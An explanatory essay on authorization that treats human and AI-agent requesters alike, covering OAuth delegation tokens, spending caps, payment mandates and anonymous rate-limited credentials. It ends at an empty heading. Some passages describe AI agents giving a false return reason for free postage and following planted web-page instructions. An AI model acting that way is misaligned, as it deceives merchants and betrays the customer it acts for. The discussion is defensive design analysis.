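# Authorization that ignores whether the actor is human or AI

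## Permission, accountability and disclosure as separate questions

Online services have to decide which requests to carry out, such as a shop order, a bank transfer or a request for a newspaper article. The operator can base this decision on whether the sender is a person or a machine, or on whether the sender has shown that it holds the rights the request requires. The second kind of authorization is actor-neutral, meaning it gives a person and a program the same answer if they hold the same rights. The choice between the two has become pressing because people now use AI agents to make such requests for them.

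An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks through tools, browsers or accounts. A person describes the goal in ordinary language and the software works out the steps. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online login), distinguishes agents from plain chatbots, which only produce text, because agents act on outside services based on decisions the model makes as it runs. The same instruction may lead to different steps on different days.

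### A refund, and the words for its parts

Suppose a customer buys a coat online, finds that it doesn't fit, and tells an AI agent to return it for a refund. The agent works in the customer's browser, which is still logged in to the shop from last week. It opens the order page, picks the coat, chooses a reason from a menu and presses the refund button. The shop's server receives these requests from the customer's account and device, in an ordinary session.

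When the customer typed a password last week, the shop authenticated the request by checking that it came from the holder of a particular credential. A credential, such as a password, key or signed token, is something a requester presents to show that it holds certain rights. After the login, the browser kept a session secret, which it sends with every later request so that the customer needn't log in again. Authorization is the further decision whether to allow a particular request, such as a refund to this account for this coat. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers, including any limits on amount, rate or time. The customer is the principal, the person on whose authority the action happens. Delegation is passing some of that authority to another party, human or software.

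The digital identity *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic device. It says a "subject" can generally be a person, an organization, a device or software, but restricts the term to natural persons for these guidelines. The guidelines are therefore written for human users, but authentication checks only for the password or device. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for people who run public services and established businesses, concludes that a valid session is evidence of control over the account but does not prove that a human performed the action. A service that wants to know whether a person took part needs a separate check. One such check, which NIST calls authentication intent, requires the user to do something, such as press a button, so that malware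 on the device can't log in without the user's knowledge.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for trading one security token for another, distinguishes two ways software can act for somebody, impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, the software holds some or all of the customer's rights and, where those rights apply, is "indistinguishable" from the customer. Under delegation, the software keeps its own identity, and the token can name both the customer and the agent. The refund agent impersonates the customer in this technical sense, which does not imply fraud.

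Impersonation can still be narrow, because the standard allows an issuer to limit it by scope, by time or to a single use. A token in the standard's worked example expires after one minute. A shop could issue a token good for one refund on one order without recording whether a person or a program would present it. Limiting what a credential allows is therefore separate from labelling who carries it. The customer's ordinary browser session does neither, so an agent using it can do anything the account allows, which in many shops includes changing the delivery address.

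### One refund, three answers

Before allowing a refund on a coat, a shop needs to know that this account bought it, that the return window is open, that it hasn't already paid the refund, and that the money will go back to the original card. These facts are the same whether a person or software requests the refund. Where a service can't tell who is acting, Loosemore recommends limiting the action itself with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt, and a way to undo it. A shop might send $80 back to the original card automatically and ask the customer to confirm before sending $800 to a new one. That confirmation does involve a person, but only where the action is risky, and the shop would ask for it whoever had made the request.

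It is harder to decide who is accountable for the refund. Suppose the customer told the agent that the coat didn't fit, and the agent chose "arrived damaged" because that option came with free postage. The shop has now paid out on a false statement that the customer never made, and its records show only the customer's account, with no sign that an agent acted. According to South, services often log an agent's action in the same form as the user's own, so nobody can tell them apart later. This matters because a click by the customer is decent evidence of what the customer wanted, while a click by the agent is evidence of how it interpreted an instruction. The customer, the company running the agent and the shop that accepted the claim unchecked could each be held responsible for the loss. Loosemore warns that the vocabulary of principal and agent neither makes software a legal person nor settles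 who pays.

Disclosure means telling a person that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-made content, so the need for it depends on who receives the message. If the agent fills in an automated refund form, there may be nobody to tell. If it argues in a chat with the shop's support staff for an exception to the deadline, the employee may have good reason to want to know that they are talking to software. A shop that answers through its own chatbot also has something to disclose to the customer, whether or not the customer has sent an agent.

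Small changes to the story show that the three questions can have different answers. An agent that says it is an AI and asks for a refund on day 45 of a 30-day window has disclosed everything but still gets no money. A human thief who logs in with a stolen password has no AI to disclose, and the shop may well pay, but the account's owner is not to blame. If the customer's agent had told the truth about the coat, the refund would have been proper, even though the shop never learned that software had asked for it.

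### How "is it human?" came to mean "is it harmful?"

Services began testing for humanity because software let a few people repeat small actions an enormous number of times. In 2003, *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, gave the standard definition of a CAPTCHA as a program that generates and grades tests that most humans can pass but current computer programs can't. Yahoo! used one that asked users to read and type a distorted word, to stop programs from registering for email accounts. A CAPTCHA is one kind of bot detector, a system that infers from puzzles, device signals or behaviour whether a visitor is automated.

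The abuses that von Ahn and colleagues listed all depended on volume. In November 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science and recorded voters' internet addresses to stop repeat voting. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that got round this and voted thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote their own. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000. Elsewhere, bots were opening thousands of free email accounts a minute. Von Ahn and colleagues also cited a proposal to use CAPTCHAs against programs that guess passwords by trying every possibility. A single extra vote, spare account or wrong password does little damage, but thousands are harmful. Software was the easy way to produce thousands, so checking that a user was human was a rough way to check for harm.

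CAPTCHAs were always a rough test of whether a user was human. In 2010, *Re: CAPTCHAs*, by Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, described a trade that resold human labour in real time to solve the puzzles. Anyone willing to pay could have a person pass the test and a program use the access. The paper concluded that CAPTCHAs increasingly made sense in economic terms, as a cost imposed on abuse.

Retail return fraud shows that some unwanted actors are human. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that the National Retail Federation (NRF), a US trade body, found 9% of all returns to be fraudulent. Happy Returns, a company that handles returns for retailers, traces nearly one in five fraudulent orders in its 2026 data to organized networks, and NRF (2026) says these groups recruit through social media. A person recruited this way would pass any test for being human and could still file a false claim.

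Wanted bots are just as ordinary. Search engines send them, and a shop that blocks them disappears from search results. Automation has also stopped being a sign that something odd is going on: by Cloudflare's count, which The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* reports, automated traffic makes up roughly 57% of web requests. (That is a share of requests and not of visitors. One busy crawler can make a great many.)

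AI can now increase the volume of submissions to a service without any bot using the service itself. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a commercial AI platform launched to file them. The published cases of this sort involve people, campaigns and professional representatives using AI, not autonomous agents using the service. A human presence check, which establishes that a person took part in a particular action, could let all the Dutch objections through. Many of them may also be well founded, so the municipality must manage the extra work and has no obvious class of visitor to exclude.

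Control of a session can also pass between a human and an AI. A customer might browse a shop, hand the checkout to an assistant and take over again to track the parcel. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report seeing shifts from human to agent and back in data from a Cloudflare tool that monitors behaviour throughout a visit. In one 24-hour period the tool logged 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones (roughly, websites). They don't report how often control shifts, and Cloudflare sells bot detection, so the observation establishes that mixed sessions exist but gives little indication of how common they are. Such a session can't be correctly classified as simply human or bot, and a test at login applies only to whoever was in control at that point.

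### Drop it, label it, or require it

Some would drop the distinction between humans and AI from access decisions. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that websites should look at what a client does, though the company still calls the ability to detect automation critical. Others would keep the distinction as a label on the credential. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that third parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which user it acts for and what it has permission to do. The oldest position is to admit only humans, as von Ahn and colleagues proposed for online polls because they thought nobody could trust the results otherwise.

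The labelling position leaves open who gets to read the label. South wants it in the audit log, to show both who authorized the refund and which agent made it, and also wants an agent's model and version to be used in risk-based access decisions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, similarly proposes that access systems distinguish agents from humans and enforce decisions based on the agent's identity. An auditor can use the label even if the refund decision doesn't depend on it. If the decision does depend on it, the shop may refuse an agent a refund that it would have given the customer on the same facts. *Provable Authority* (2026) shows that a design can record the label and still apply common rules. Its protocol treats an agent as one of four classes of subject, but checks the agent's authority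 against the same organizational record that it uses for human delegates.

A label also helps only with declared agents, which identify themselves to the service as software. Booth and colleagues limit their first effort to agents inside enterprises and set aside external agents from untrusted sources. From the shop's perspective, the refund agent is one of these external agents. Loosemore plans for both declared and undeclared agents, and therefore emphasizes limits that work when no evidence arrives.

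Whether a system should admit only humans depends largely on whether being human matters in itself or stands in for something else. A poll is supposed to count people, so a program's vote spoils it even if the program votes only once. A personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one, would be the right check there. A refund for a coat depends on the purchase and the coat, whether a person or a program requests it.

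### Which evidence answers which question

Access control theory bears on permission. It can establish whether a service can decide a request from the credential alone, and what an attacker would have to break to bypass that decision. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of current proposals, shows the limits of these guarantees. Cryptography can prevent an agent from expanding its rights when it passes them to another agent, but in some designs an AI model chooses the initial scope of those rights, and a valid signature doesn't show that it chose well. Laboratory tests of permission limits can measure this weakness directly by counting how often an agent that has misread its task, or that an attacker has hijacked, succeeds in doing something it shouldn't.

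Tests of detectors measure whether a shop could tell the agent from the customer. Any entry condition depends on that ability, and so does enforcing disclosure against software that doesn't disclose itself. Even a perfect detector, though, would not show whether the coat arrived damaged. Measurements of systems in use can show, as laboratory tests can't, how many agents declare themselves and how broad a scope people actually grant when they are in a hurry.

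Incident reports are most useful on accountability because they show whether anyone traced an action to a responsible party, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed and made public. Courts decide who is legally responsible. They may also have to decide whether a customer's permission is enough when the shop objects, as in Amazon's suit against Perplexity over an AI browser that shops inside customers' accounts. Disclosure statutes determine whom a business has to tell, and a statute can impose that duty without giving a shop any reason to refuse a refund.

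## How access control can ignore what kind of actor is asking

Programs acted for people long before AI agents existed. On the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, a person typed a command and a program opened the file, so the designers of access control needed rules that covered both. Most of those rules applied in the same way to people and programs.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for controlling access to stored information. One of them, least privilege, limits "every program and every user" to the rights needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline whose reservation agents can make and cancel bookings for passengers they can name. Boarding agents can also print the passenger list for their own flights. The airline keeps the list from reservation agents so that a police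 request for it reaches the right level of management. Software doing the reservation agents' job wouldn't need the list either.

Another principle is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. A faulty permission rule tends to refuse someone who should get in, which people notice quickly, while a faulty exclusion rule tends to let in someone who shouldn't, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A bot detector excludes suspected machines, so when it misses an agent, the shop gets no sign of the error, and the agent can do whatever the session allows.

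### Lists, tickets and "speaks for"

Saltzer and Schroeder describe two ways to guard an object. The guard can hold a list of authorized users and check each requester's identity against it. Or users can hold unforgeable tickets, one for each object they may use, and the guard checks only the ticket, as a lock opens for any matching key. Such a ticket is called a capability, a term Dennis and Van Horn introduced in 1966. It identifies an object and carries the right to use it in certain ways.

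Tickets make authorization actor-neutral because the guard checks the ticket without identifying its holder. But the guard also has no information about how the holder got the ticket, which Saltzer and Schroeder say makes accountability hard to pinpoint. With a list, every program carries a label for the user accountable for it. Saltzer and Schroeder call the accountable entity a principal. A committee whose members must all agree can be one principal, and a single person can have two, one with access to valuable data and one without, to prevent accidents. The label is the same whether the user typed the command or left a program running overnight.

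Most real systems combine the two methods. A guard with a list stands at the entrance and hands out temporary tickets, which simpler guards inside accept. Website logins work much the same way, with the session secret as the temporary ticket.

In 1992 Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber worked out the logic of delegation across a network. If A "speaks for" B, a service may treat any statement A makes as B's. A and B can be people, machines, programs or encryption keys. These relations can be chained, so if a key speaks for a browser session and the session speaks for a customer, a request signed with the key counts as the customer's. No link in the chain has to be a person, as long as the service verifies each one. For cases where full authority would be too much, the theory includes a combined principal, such as "assistant for customer", which keeps both names. A service can then give the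 assistant fewer rights than the customer has.

### The confused deputy

A program with legitimate permissions can do harm if someone else directs how it uses them. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage records there. When one user named the company's billing file, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing data.

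The user had no right to touch the billing file. A university lecture on the case, *The Confused Deputy*, traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own and the user's. The system checked whether the compiler had the right to write to the file, but not whose authority it was using for that write. Tymshare's engineers tried adding clauses to the rules for opening files, but new permissions opened holes in secure programs and new restrictions broke legitimate ones. The last version of the rules that Hardy wrote down needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

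Capabilities avoid the problem by combining a file's name with the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file. A human clerk with keys to every cabinet can make the same mistake by filing papers wherever a visitor says. An AI agent that reads a web page containing planted instructions is in a similar position, because it has the customer's authority while receiving directions from a stranger.

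### A refund token, field by field

The OAuth token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues puts these ideas into a format that web services can use. Suppose the customer with the ill-fitting $80 coat wants an agent to get the refund, and the shop supports delegation.

The customer logs in, and the shop's login server issues a subject token, which represents the customer. This token can include a "may_act" entry naming the agent as allowed to act for the customer. The agent sends the subject token to the login server with an actor token, which represents the agent. It also specifies which service it is requesting access to and what it would do there. Without an actor token, the exchange can produce only impersonation. The server should also authenticate the software making the exchange, because otherwise anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

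The server then validates both tokens and applies the shop's policy. It can refuse, or grant less than the agent requested, in which case it has to state the scope it granted. If all is well, it could issue a token with these contents:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "sub": "customer-5071",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent-12" },
  "scope": "refund:create",
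  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
    "order": "48213",
    "max_amount": "80.00",
    "currency": "USD",
    "pay_to": "original_card"
  }],
  "jti": "r-9f27",
  "nbf": 1796126400,
  "exp": 1796127000
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is the login server, and the audience ("aud") is the only service that should accept the token. The subject ("sub") is the customer, and the actor ("act") is the agent. Scope in OAuth is a list of short labels, too coarse for an order number or an amount, so the token puts those in a field from a later OAuth extension. The serial number ("jti") lets the refund service reject a second use. The last two lines give the token's start and end times, ten minutes apart, in seconds since 1970. The refund service checks the login server's signature and each of these limits, then checks the facts of the purchase as it would for anybody.

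This format does not record whether the actor is a person or a program. In Jones and colleagues' examples, the "act" entry holds an administrator's email address in one token and a service's web address in another. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) regards this as a gap because existing specifications provide no consistent way to classify types of actor. He proposes a way to do so. A shop can still have a policy about a particular actor, because the standard lets a service consider the current actor's identity.

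The refund service needs the payment service to send the money. It exchanges the agent's token for a new one that is valid for one minute and allows only a single $80 credit to the original card. In the new token, the refund service is the current actor, and the agent moves to a nested entry inside it. The standard allows the payment service to base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, but forbids it from using earlier actors. The payment service therefore has a record that an agent started the chain, but can't refuse the payment for that reason.

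The standard permits narrower tokens at each step but doesn't require them, so narrowing depends on the login server's policy. A token with two scopes that works at three services grants both scopes at all three, which makes six permissions, and the agent may have needed only one. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also point out that token exchange has no shared rules for preserving and validating the path of actors over successive exchanges. Their draft defines six ways to do this.

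Revocation is another weak point because cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens derived from it, although a system can arrange for that. If the customer changes their mind two minutes after the server issues the refund token, the agent may be able to use it for another eight minutes. Shorter token lifetimes limit this exposure but require more frequent exchanges. Alternatively, the service can check the token's current status before acting. *Provable Authority*, a payment-approval design from the company ChainIT, varies this check with the risk, so a routine payment to a known payee can rely on a recent status record, while a payment to a new payee requires a live check.

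### Signed purchase mandates

The shop in this example runs its own login server, but a purchase also involves a card network and a bank, which need evidence they can check for themselves. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed statements of what the customer has authorized. According to *Provable Authority*, a hash ties each mandate to the transaction's contents. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes, so a signature for one basket can't pass as approval of another. European payment rules already require something similar, an authentication code linked to a specific amount and payee.

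In the version of AP2 that Google released in September 2025, the kind of mandate a customer signs depends on whether they are present for the purchase. A customer who sees the final basket signs a cart mandate for those items at that price. A customer who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, which sets the conditions under which the agent can buy, for example a certain pair of shoes if the price falls below $100 before Friday. The card network and the customer's bank then receive a payment mandate showing that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

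This mark is useful in a dispute because it shows whether the customer approved an exact basket or a set of conditions, and what they were. It would be just as useful if a human assistant had done the shopping. The bank could also use it to treat purchases by absent customers as riskier, but AP2 leaves that choice to the bank. A mandate can't make a vague instruction precise. Many coats fit the instruction "a warm coat for under $300", and the signature will be valid whichever one the agent picks. A valid mandate also needs protection against reuse, and Provable Authority cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use checks to AP2.

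### Limits that human slowness used to supply

Many permissions were safe only because people are slow. In an early example, Saltzer and Schroeder thought a four-letter password might be adequate if an attacker had to type each guess at a terminal. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, such passwords, so trying them all at one guess every five seconds would take about 26 days without a break. A computer testing a million a second would finish in under half a second, so most of the protection came from the slowness of typing.

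A shop clerk who may give refunds of up to $50 and can process 20 an hour can pay out at most $8,000 in an eight-hour day. The shop may never have written that limit down, because no clerk could exceed it. If an AI agent with the same permission issues two refunds a second, it can make 57,600 refunds in eight hours and pay out $2.88 million, 360 times as much.

| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds per hour | 20 | 7,200 |
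| Most paid out in eight hours, no daily cap | $8,000 | $2,880,000 |
| Most paid out under a $2,000 daily cap | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Time to reach the $2,000 cap | 2 hours | 20 seconds |

Suppose a credential allows refunds of up to *m* dollars each, its holder can make *r* refunds an hour for *T* hours, and the total can't exceed a cap *C*. The most it can pay out is the smaller of *C* and *m* × *r* × *T*. Without a cap, this maximum depends on *r*, which varies with the actor. If the cap is low enough, the maximum is *C* and no longer depends on *r*, so the shop doesn't need to know who or what is making the refunds. The credential's scope therefore has to include the limits that human slowness once supplied.

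Setting the cap at $8,000 would reproduce the old hidden limit exactly, so the clerk would never notice it. The agent could still reach that figure in 80 seconds, before a supervisor had time to look. The shop might therefore add a rate limit of 20 refunds an hour, which wouldn't slow the clerk down either.

Some details of a spending cap matter more with software than with people. If the shop gives ten agents a $2,000 cap each, they can spend $20,000 in total, so it may need a shared cap as well. Two simultaneous requests can also break a cap if the system checks both against the remaining balance before deducting either. In an example from *Provable Authority*, two $4,000 payments arrive together when only $5,000 of the monthly allowance remains. The system handles them in order and reserves the money before approving anything, so one goes through and the other fails.

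Where a limit is enforced also matters, because the model may misread an instruction in its prompt, or an attacker may override it. In October 2026, ServiceNow, a business software company, launched a product that enforces limits outside the model. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a demonstration of the product in which an agent allowed to issue refunds under $25 issued one for $18. Neely also warns that an agent's explanation of a transaction is weak evidence in a dispute, so the system needs a separate record of what the principal authorized and what happened.

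People provide safeguards besides slowness. A clerk may notice that a supplier's bank account has changed, or that the same customer has returned three coats this month. A shop can turn these checks into rules, such as requiring confirmation of any new bank account. A clerk's suspicion about a customer's story is much harder to turn into a rule.

### Naming the agent, or checking the same record

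*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South and colleagues, proposes a credential that lets a service recognize when it is dealing with an AI agent. The credential builds on OAuth and uses three tokens. An ordinary ID token describes the user. An agent token identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations. A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and specifies what the agent may do, when that permission expires, and where a service can check whether it has been revoked.

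South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's AI agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's basic credentials. The agent can read only text, so it skips a specialist's video assessment. It adds a standard note that it hasn't used all the available information, but the doctor overlooks the note and may go on to make a poor treatment decision. If the credential had declared the agent's limitation, the portal could have requested a human review of the video. The example is a good argument for disclosing what an agent can't do, but a weaker one for a general AI label, since another agent might handle video well and a hurried human assistant might skip it.

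The same proposal enforces limits through controls that ignore the label. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which specifies the work an agent may do, from resource scoping, which specifies the files, accounts and tools it may use. They recommend enforcing resource limits through structured rules, partly because these work the same way whether the user delegates to an AI agent, a script or a more traditional workflow. If someone tricks the model, the rules still limit what it can reach. A user might write that an agent can edit the folders for one project but not the financial ones. A language model then drafts the formal rule, and the user checks it before it takes effect. The user could miss a mistake in the draft, and people who get too many approval requests start accepting them without reading them.

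The credential also poses a privacy risk, because an identity provider that handles all of a user's agents can see which services they visit and build a profile of the user. South and colleagues suggest using different pseudonyms at different services, though this makes the system more complicated.

*Provable Authority* describes the ChainIT Authority Protocol, which starts from an organization's record of who may do what. In the main example, Acme Corp authorizes Jane, its finance director, to approve vendor payments of up to $100,000, with a second approver required above $25,000. The same record lets Jane delegate to a purchasing agent, but only for payments to approved cloud-service vendors, up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a month. The agent can't pass these rights on.

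A $3,800 invoice from an established vendor goes through without human involvement. When the agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor, Jane and a second approver must both approve that exact transaction, and their approval doesn't raise the agent's limit for future payments. Jane's own $60,000 wire to a long-standing supplier also needs a second approver. If anybody changes the supplier's bank account after the first approval, the transaction's fingerprint changes and the approvals no longer count. This protects human staff against an ordinary kind of fraud, even when no agent is involved.

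The protocol does treat agents differently in some respects. Each agent needs a registration and a protected key tied to its software, and the AI model never gets unrestricted access to bank credentials. These measures help the system recognize and contain agents, but the authority check is the same for agents and humans. ChainIT sells the system and reports no tests of it, so the paper is evidence that such a design can be specified in detail, but not that it works under attack.

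The two designs can be used together. A shop could log the agent's identity from South and colleagues' credential and use a common authority record to decide whether to give the refund.

### When no agent declares itself

Both designs depend on the agent presenting its own credential. When it does, Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* briefing advises the service to verify the operator's digital signature, check that the customer's permission covers the exact action and hasn't expired, and then apply the service's own limits. When an undeclared agent works through the customer's browser, the service can rely only on those limits. Loosemore adds that bot detection may sometimes reveal that software is in control, but it can't reliably show whether the customer authorized the action.

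Limits on the action also protect against agents that identify themselves honestly and then go wrong. A hijacked agent may have a genuine signature and a genuine customer. If the shop caps refunds and confirms any change of payment card directly with the customer, the damage is limited whether or not the shop has identified the agent.

The customer can set limits too. In *My first agentic purchase. Rubicon crossed*, Loosemore (2026) describes letting an AI agent search his email to find out which blade his saw needed and then buy it. He gave the agent a temporary virtual debit card linked to savings of £20. The purchase went smoothly, so the limit was never tested, but the bank would have enforced it without knowing that software was using the card. The card did not restrict what the agent could read in his email, which may have been more valuable to a thief than the £20.

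Payments suit this approach because money is easy to count and a bank can often reverse a transaction. Loosemore doesn't yet know whether it will work for benefits, health or housing. A benefits office can cap the number of claims, but a wrong statement in a single claim could leave a family without income for months, and a spending limit doesn't cover that kind of harm.

### Hijacking and judgement

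Tight scopes help whether the actor is a human or an agent. Strangers can hijack agents, but that risk doesn't seem to require separate rules, because human staff also follow instructions from impostors, as the fraud with the changed bank account shows. An agent whose only credential is the $80 refund token can't change the delivery address, even if it lacks a good clerk's judgement and tries to follow persuasive instructions on a web page.

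Limiting a credential's scope doesn't help when the attacker wants something the credential allows. A hidden instruction could lead the agent to give a false reason for the return, and the customer's token would still be valid. A trick that works on one copy of a model may also work on every other copy, whereas a con artist has to persuade each clerk separately. If the trick worked on the agents of 10,000 customers, each with a token for $80, the shop could lose $800,000 without any token exceeding its limit. The shop would also need a limit on total refunds, or an alarm when they rise sharply, and either can apply to human and AI requesters alike.

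A principal can consider an actor's judgement when deciding which credential to give it. Jane has a limit of $100,000 and gives her agent one of $5,000, presumably because she trusts it less than herself. She might give a new trainee a $5,000 limit for the same reason. Actor-neutral authorization requires the service to apply a credential's limits consistently, but lets the principal consider who or what will use the credential.

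That division of labour doesn't work when an agent uses the customer's ordinary login, because nobody has chosen a narrower scope for it. The shop must then either let the agent use all of the account's powers or restrict those powers for everyone. If it restricts them, customers who do their own shopping will have to confirm some actions that they otherwise wouldn't. This is a drawback of treating everyone alike, and a shop can reduce it by requiring confirmation only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

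Some permissions are broad because an institution relies on a person's judgement. A hospital may let doctors open any patient's record in an emergency, trusting them to recognize one. A cap or expiry time can't express that condition. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "prescript" as a rule that must be followed before access, such as stating a reason. It discourages abuse by creating an opportunity for human judgement. If software can satisfy the prescript automatically, that opportunity disappears, and the hospital would have to write down what counts as an emergency or require a person to decide.

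### What a bound on damage covers

Access control can guarantee an upper limit on what the holder of a credential can do, whoever or whatever the holder is. The guarantee holds only if every request goes through the check, nobody can forge a credential, and the system updates spending totals before it approves the next request. Saltzer and Schroeder were cautious about meeting such conditions in practice, because testers had broken into many general-purpose systems and nobody knew how to build one without flaws. They also warned that focusing on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system as a whole.

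Even a perfect check doesn't ensure that the holder uses the credential well. *Provable Authority* lists several harms that its design doesn't prevent, including an authorized person being deceived about an invoice, approvers colluding, and an attacker taking over a legitimate agent while it can still use its key. In each case, the request can satisfy every formal rule, as can a refund request that gives a false reason for the return.

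## Visitors without accounts, and rules that need a real person

The refund agent worked through a customer's account, so the shop had a credential to check, but a first-time visitor to a newspaper's website usually has none. Rules such as one vote per person are difficult for a different reason, because a service can't apply them without establishing something about people. Both cases test how much a service can decide without asking whether the sender is human.

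### The anonymous visitor

A server built for 100 requests a second has to drop some if it receives 200. In its April 2026 post against sorting visitors into bots and humans, Cloudflare notes that dropping requests at random works but also turns away welcome visitors. Sites therefore use each request's internet address and other clues to guess who is behind it. A site might block an address that sends ten times as many requests as other addresses do. If the address belongs to a VPN, which routes many people's traffic through shared addresses, the site might instead let it send 100 requests a second rather than 10.

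These guesses get worse as people change how they browse. Cloudflare's examples include an enthusiast who automates a concert booking for the moment sales open at night, and a company that routes its employees' traffic through a proxy. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an AI assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand. Site owners want to know, for example, whether traffic is an attack, or whether a crawler sends back enough readers to justify its load. Large operators can identify themselves by signing their requests, as OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service do. Cloudflare doesn't want individual readers, or the assistants working for them, to have to do the same.

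The site still has to limit people it can't identify. Cloudflare describes this as a trilemma, in which a system can have only two of three properties: decentralized, anonymous and accountable. Most of the web is decentralized and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can come back under a new identity. "Log in with" buttons are decentralized and accountable, but they reveal the user's activity to a third party. A system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs common rules and somebody to enforce them, and Cloudflare knows of no widely used system that offers both anonymity and accountability for the same party. Whether a system can have all three properties depends partly on what cryptography can do.

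### Privacy Pass, step by step

Privacy Pass began as a way to spare users of the anonymity network Tor repeated CAPTCHAs. It lets visitors prove that they passed an earlier check without revealing who they are. An attester checks something about the client, which is the visitor's browser or agent. An issuer signs tokens for clients that pass, and the website, called the origin, accepts them.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) applies this to an agent that orders pizza. The user logs in to the AI platform, which acts as attester and might allow each user 100 tokens an hour. The client picks a random 32-byte string and blinds (disguises) it before sending it to the issuer, which signs it without learning the original. The client then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original string. The string and signature together form the token. When the agent uses the token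 to request the menu, the pizzeria's site checks that the signature is valid and that it has not received that string before, then returns the menu.

An example with small numbers shows why nobody can link the two steps, though real keys have more than 600 digits. Suppose every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33, the issuer signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check a signature by cubing it. The client wants a signature on 5. It picks a random number, 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7. The issuer computes 7⁷, which leaves 28, and sends that back. The client divides by 2 and gets 14, the same signature the issuer would have produced for 5 directly. The pizzeria cubes 14 and gets 5, so the signature is valid. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the pizzeria only 5 and 14. A different random number would have turned a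 different message into the same 7, so they can't tell from their records that the two pairs belong together.

A token proves only what the attester checked. If the attester used a CAPTCHA, every site that accepts the token relies on a test of whether the visitor is human. If it checked for a paid subscription, a person and their agent qualify equally. Privacy Pass can therefore support actor-neutral authorization but doesn't guarantee it. It works at scale, with Cloudflare handling billions of tokens a day, mostly for privacy relay services, which hide users' IP addresses.

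Cloudflare also describes the protocol's limits. If a client receives 100 tokens and starts an attack with the first, the site can refuse that request but can't cancel the other 99. Sites have no way to report on the quality of an issuer's tokens, so new issuers struggle to earn trust. Each request needs its own token, and issuing 1,000 of them takes about 500 kilobytes of traffic. A client also can't safely use one token at two sites, because the sites could compare records and recognize it.

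### Credentials that keep count

Two proposed successors replace the many tokens with a single credential. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez) specifies ARC, a credential that its holder can present up to a fixed number of times. Nobody can link one presentation to another or to the credential's issuance. The limit can apply separately at each site, and the client can send several requests at once.

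Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) store a balance that the site can change but can't read. To show that it has credit left, the client uses a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. If the balance is 12, the client proves that it knows binary digits (1100) that encode the hidden balance, which rules out a negative number. The site deducts credits for the request and returns a fresh credential with the new balance. It can deduct more for suspicious behaviour, or return nothing, which ends the client's access.

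| | Privacy Pass token | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client holds | One token for each request | One credential for a fixed number of requests | One credential with a hidden balance |
| Several requests at once | Yes | Yes | No |
| Site can cut a client off early | No | No | Yes |

A newspaper that offers three free articles a month could use either ARC or ACT. Under ARC, a reader could open two articles and have an agent fetch a third, and the newspaper would refuse the fourth request whoever made it. Under ACT, the reader's balance would fall from three to zero in the same way, and the newspaper could also keep the credential of a client that tried to copy its archive. The newspaper would not learn from either method whether a person or a program read the articles.

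The new schemes have drawbacks. In Cloudflare's measurements, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential good for 1,000 presentations, against 99 milliseconds to issue 1,000 tokens of the faster existing type. But checking each ARC presentation took 0.74 milliseconds, against 0.057 for a token. Issuing and checking all 1,000 therefore takes about 741 milliseconds with ARC and 156 with tokens, so the reason to choose ARC is its extra features. In the versions Cloudflare tested, the issuer and the site must also share a secret key, which works better when one company plays both roles than when the two are strangers on the open web.

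### Does the trilemma hold?

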